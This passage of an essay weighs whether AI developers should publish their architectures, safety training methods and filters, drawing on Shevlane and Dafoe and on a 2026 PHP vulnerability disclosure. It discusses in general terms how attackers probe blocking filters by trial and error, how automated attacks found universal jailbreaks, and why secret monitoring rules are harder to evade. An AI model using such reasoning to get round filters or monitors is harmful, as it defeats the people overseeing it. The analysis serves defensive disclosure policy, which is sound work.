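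*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) praises the model but points out that it rates its factors only as "high" or "low", without numbers. Two people could agree on every factor and still disagree about whether to publish.

### Does publishing AI research help attackers?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but initially withheld the larger versions' weights because it worried about fake news and fake reviews. Critics drew on computer security to argue that attackers would build their own versions anyway and that defenders needed to study the danger. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that withholding it was futile.

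Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that both sides had borrowed too much from computer security. Programmers can often fix a software flaw completely within weeks, and computers can install the fix automatically. Many other dangers have no such fix. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

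Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 would-be attackers could make a discovery themselves, 90 could apply a published paper, and 900 could do neither. Publishing raises the number of capable attackers from 10 to 100. If the researchers also release an easy-to-use program that 600 of the remaining 900 can run, the number rises to 700. A company should therefore decide separately whether to publish the idea, the code and the weights.

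For defenders, they asked whether publication will bring in people who can find a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They left out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of companies, which could still justify publishing.

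Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is mainly about research that gives attackers a new ability, so it applies less directly to filters, which are a defence. But they warn that people can sometimes use defensive knowledge to improve an attack. The team that built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, also built a detector for them. When the team used the detector to discard the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the team trained the detector on many of them. This is a reason not to give everyone a working copy of a detector, but only a weak reason not to describe how it works.

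### Architecture, safety training and filters

Keeping the architecture secret does less to prevent misuse than keeping any other item secret, since a thief who takes the weights gets the architecture too. Publishing it wouldn't help the people defending against misuse much either, so it is close to what Swire calls the public domain. Secrecy matters more if the aim is to stay ahead of rivals, because the rivals are then the attackers, they are best able to use the information, and no later fix can undo the disclosure.

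Whether to publish the safety training method is harder to decide. Secrecy offers weak protection under all three of Swire's conditions, because customers can test a model's refusals repeatedly, learn from each answer and post what works. A description of the training might still point attackers to situations the developer overlooked. But it would also be useful to defenders. Many developers need to train models to refuse, and outside researchers have relevant expertise. Some companies release weights that run without any filter, and they can't depend on a secret held by somebody else. Publishing the general method while withholding the exact examples would probably help defenders more than attackers. The main drawback is that faults in the method may be slow to correct, because a developer may need to retrain and test the whole model.

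Filters that block requests need to be considered separately from monitoring that acts later. A blocking filter resembles the covered pit because attackers discover it by triggering it. They can explore it by trial and error, and hiding its general structure seems to delay them only modestly. Swire's exception applies to monitoring that examines patterns across many conversations and doesn't respond immediately. An attacker who doesn't know what leads to a ban can't easily practise avoiding one. So a developer could publish how its blocking filters fit together and keep the rules for investigating accounts secret.

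The exact list of warning signs behind Anthropic's nuclear filter is military in Swire's sense, meaning that publishing it would help attackers a lot and defenders little. The few large companies that need such a list can share it privately. A small developer outside that group would not get it, and this is the best reason to publish a less sensitive version.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind more than 70% of websites by some estimates, tested many of these arguments. PHP's code is public. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a website's server without a password. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Calif found them in August through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models OpenAI otherwise restricts.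 Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026) also credits OpenAI and the security company Wiz.

Making PHP's code public hadn't guaranteed that it would get enough attention. Calif recalls that the researcher Stefan Esser found a related flaw in 2004 and thought the attack too dangerous to release. PHP had an outside security audit in 2024, its first in several years, and one of the two new flaws dates back to that audit. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), PHP's security team couldn't agree on a repair. The options threatened to break existing programs, create other weaknesses or require changes to many extensions that other people maintained. Nobody had yet shown the flaw could let an attacker take over a server, and the few developers who understood the code were busy, so work stalled repeatedly for months.

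The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, called this a "structural failure" and asked companies that depend on PHP to pay for security work (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). The flaw had remained even though the 2024 audit did what supporters of open design want. The AI-assisted audit made the problem urgent. Calif contacted the PHP Foundation's security engineer with a working attack (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*).

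The PHP project publishes its code, but it still needed to keep some flaws secret temporarily. Current AI models can quickly turn the description of a flaw into a working attack, so the companies involved tried to keep quiet until the repair was ready. They planned to release the repair on 22 October. On 20 October, an anonymous post about the flaws appeared on the forum Hacker News, and screenshots spread after the post was removed. The security firm watchTowr, which had been expected to wait, then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP released the repair a day early.

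Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, writes that the PHP2Shell leak was right about how serious the danger was but got most details wrong and omitted the measure that would have protected websites in the meantime. Attackers learned from it that there was something worth looking for. Website owners were misled about how to protect themselves, and some took their sites offline. A planned publication can at least inform both sides at the same time and give defenders correct instructions.

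Attackers may have known the secret even earlier. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, on 17 October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, adds that attempts became widespread soon after the repair came out and that many servers were running outdated versions. But the evidence for early attacks is contested. Chainguard, a secure software supplier, shipped repairs ahead of schedule, citing reports of attacks. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up.

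Early repairs are risky for open code because anyone can compare the old and new versions and see what changed. The PHP team couldn't avoid this by telling only people it trusted, since the owners of millions of websites needed to install the update. A company that hosts an AI model can change a filter on its own servers without showing attackers the repair, although they may notice that an old jailbreak no longer works.

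### Whether AI auditing changes the balance

Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did. If so, the case is encouraging for open design, because it eases the worry that nobody will read what a designer publishes. An AI model can review dull code, so the PHP Foundation didn't have to find a volunteer interested in how the language handles running out of memory.

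Attackers can use AI too, and in Anderson's model the tie returns if both sides get the same tool at the same time and use it equally, so timing matters. If a tool does ten hours of human work in one, an attacker who needed 1,000 hours to find a flaw after 10,000 hours of testing now needs only 100. To bring that back up to 1,000, defenders must raise total testing to the equivalent of 100,000 human hours, which takes another 9,000 hours with the tool. One copy would need about a year, but 90 copies could do it in about four days. A short head start, such as the one OpenAI gave PHP by offering it restricted models, could therefore make up for most of the attackers' gain.

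That calculation assumes that owners repair flaws as soon as they find them, and PHP's didn't. The repair came about two months after the AI-assisted discovery and about two years after the human audit. AI auditing may only lengthen the list of known faults that the same few people have to fix. By 26 October, researchers had reported another major related flaw, which wasn't getting an emergency patch (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*). An owner with a long list of unrepaired faults has more to lose from a leak than one who never looked for any.

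AI auditing also helps owners of secret designs, who can run the tools on their own code and get some of the scrutiny that used to require outsiders, without revealing the design to attackers. This weakens one practical argument for openness. But an owner can still find a flaw and ignore it, and customers have no way to know that the audit took place.

AI probably makes secrecy less effective, because attackers can use it to work out what the owner has hidden. If AI reduced λ from 4 to 1.5 in the example above, an attacker without the design would need 1,500 hours instead of 4,000. Automated attacks have already found universal jailbreaks when their only feedback was whether a filter blocked each request.

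The PHP case is better evidence about ordinary code than about filters. An auditor can follow the instructions in a program's source code to a particular mistake. A filter's behaviour comes largely from its trained weights, and no human or AI auditor can yet read those weights and list the harmful requests the filter will miss. AI auditing should be good at catching faults in the surrounding software, like the programming mistake in Anthropic's prototype, but testers still have to attack the filter itself to find out what it misses.
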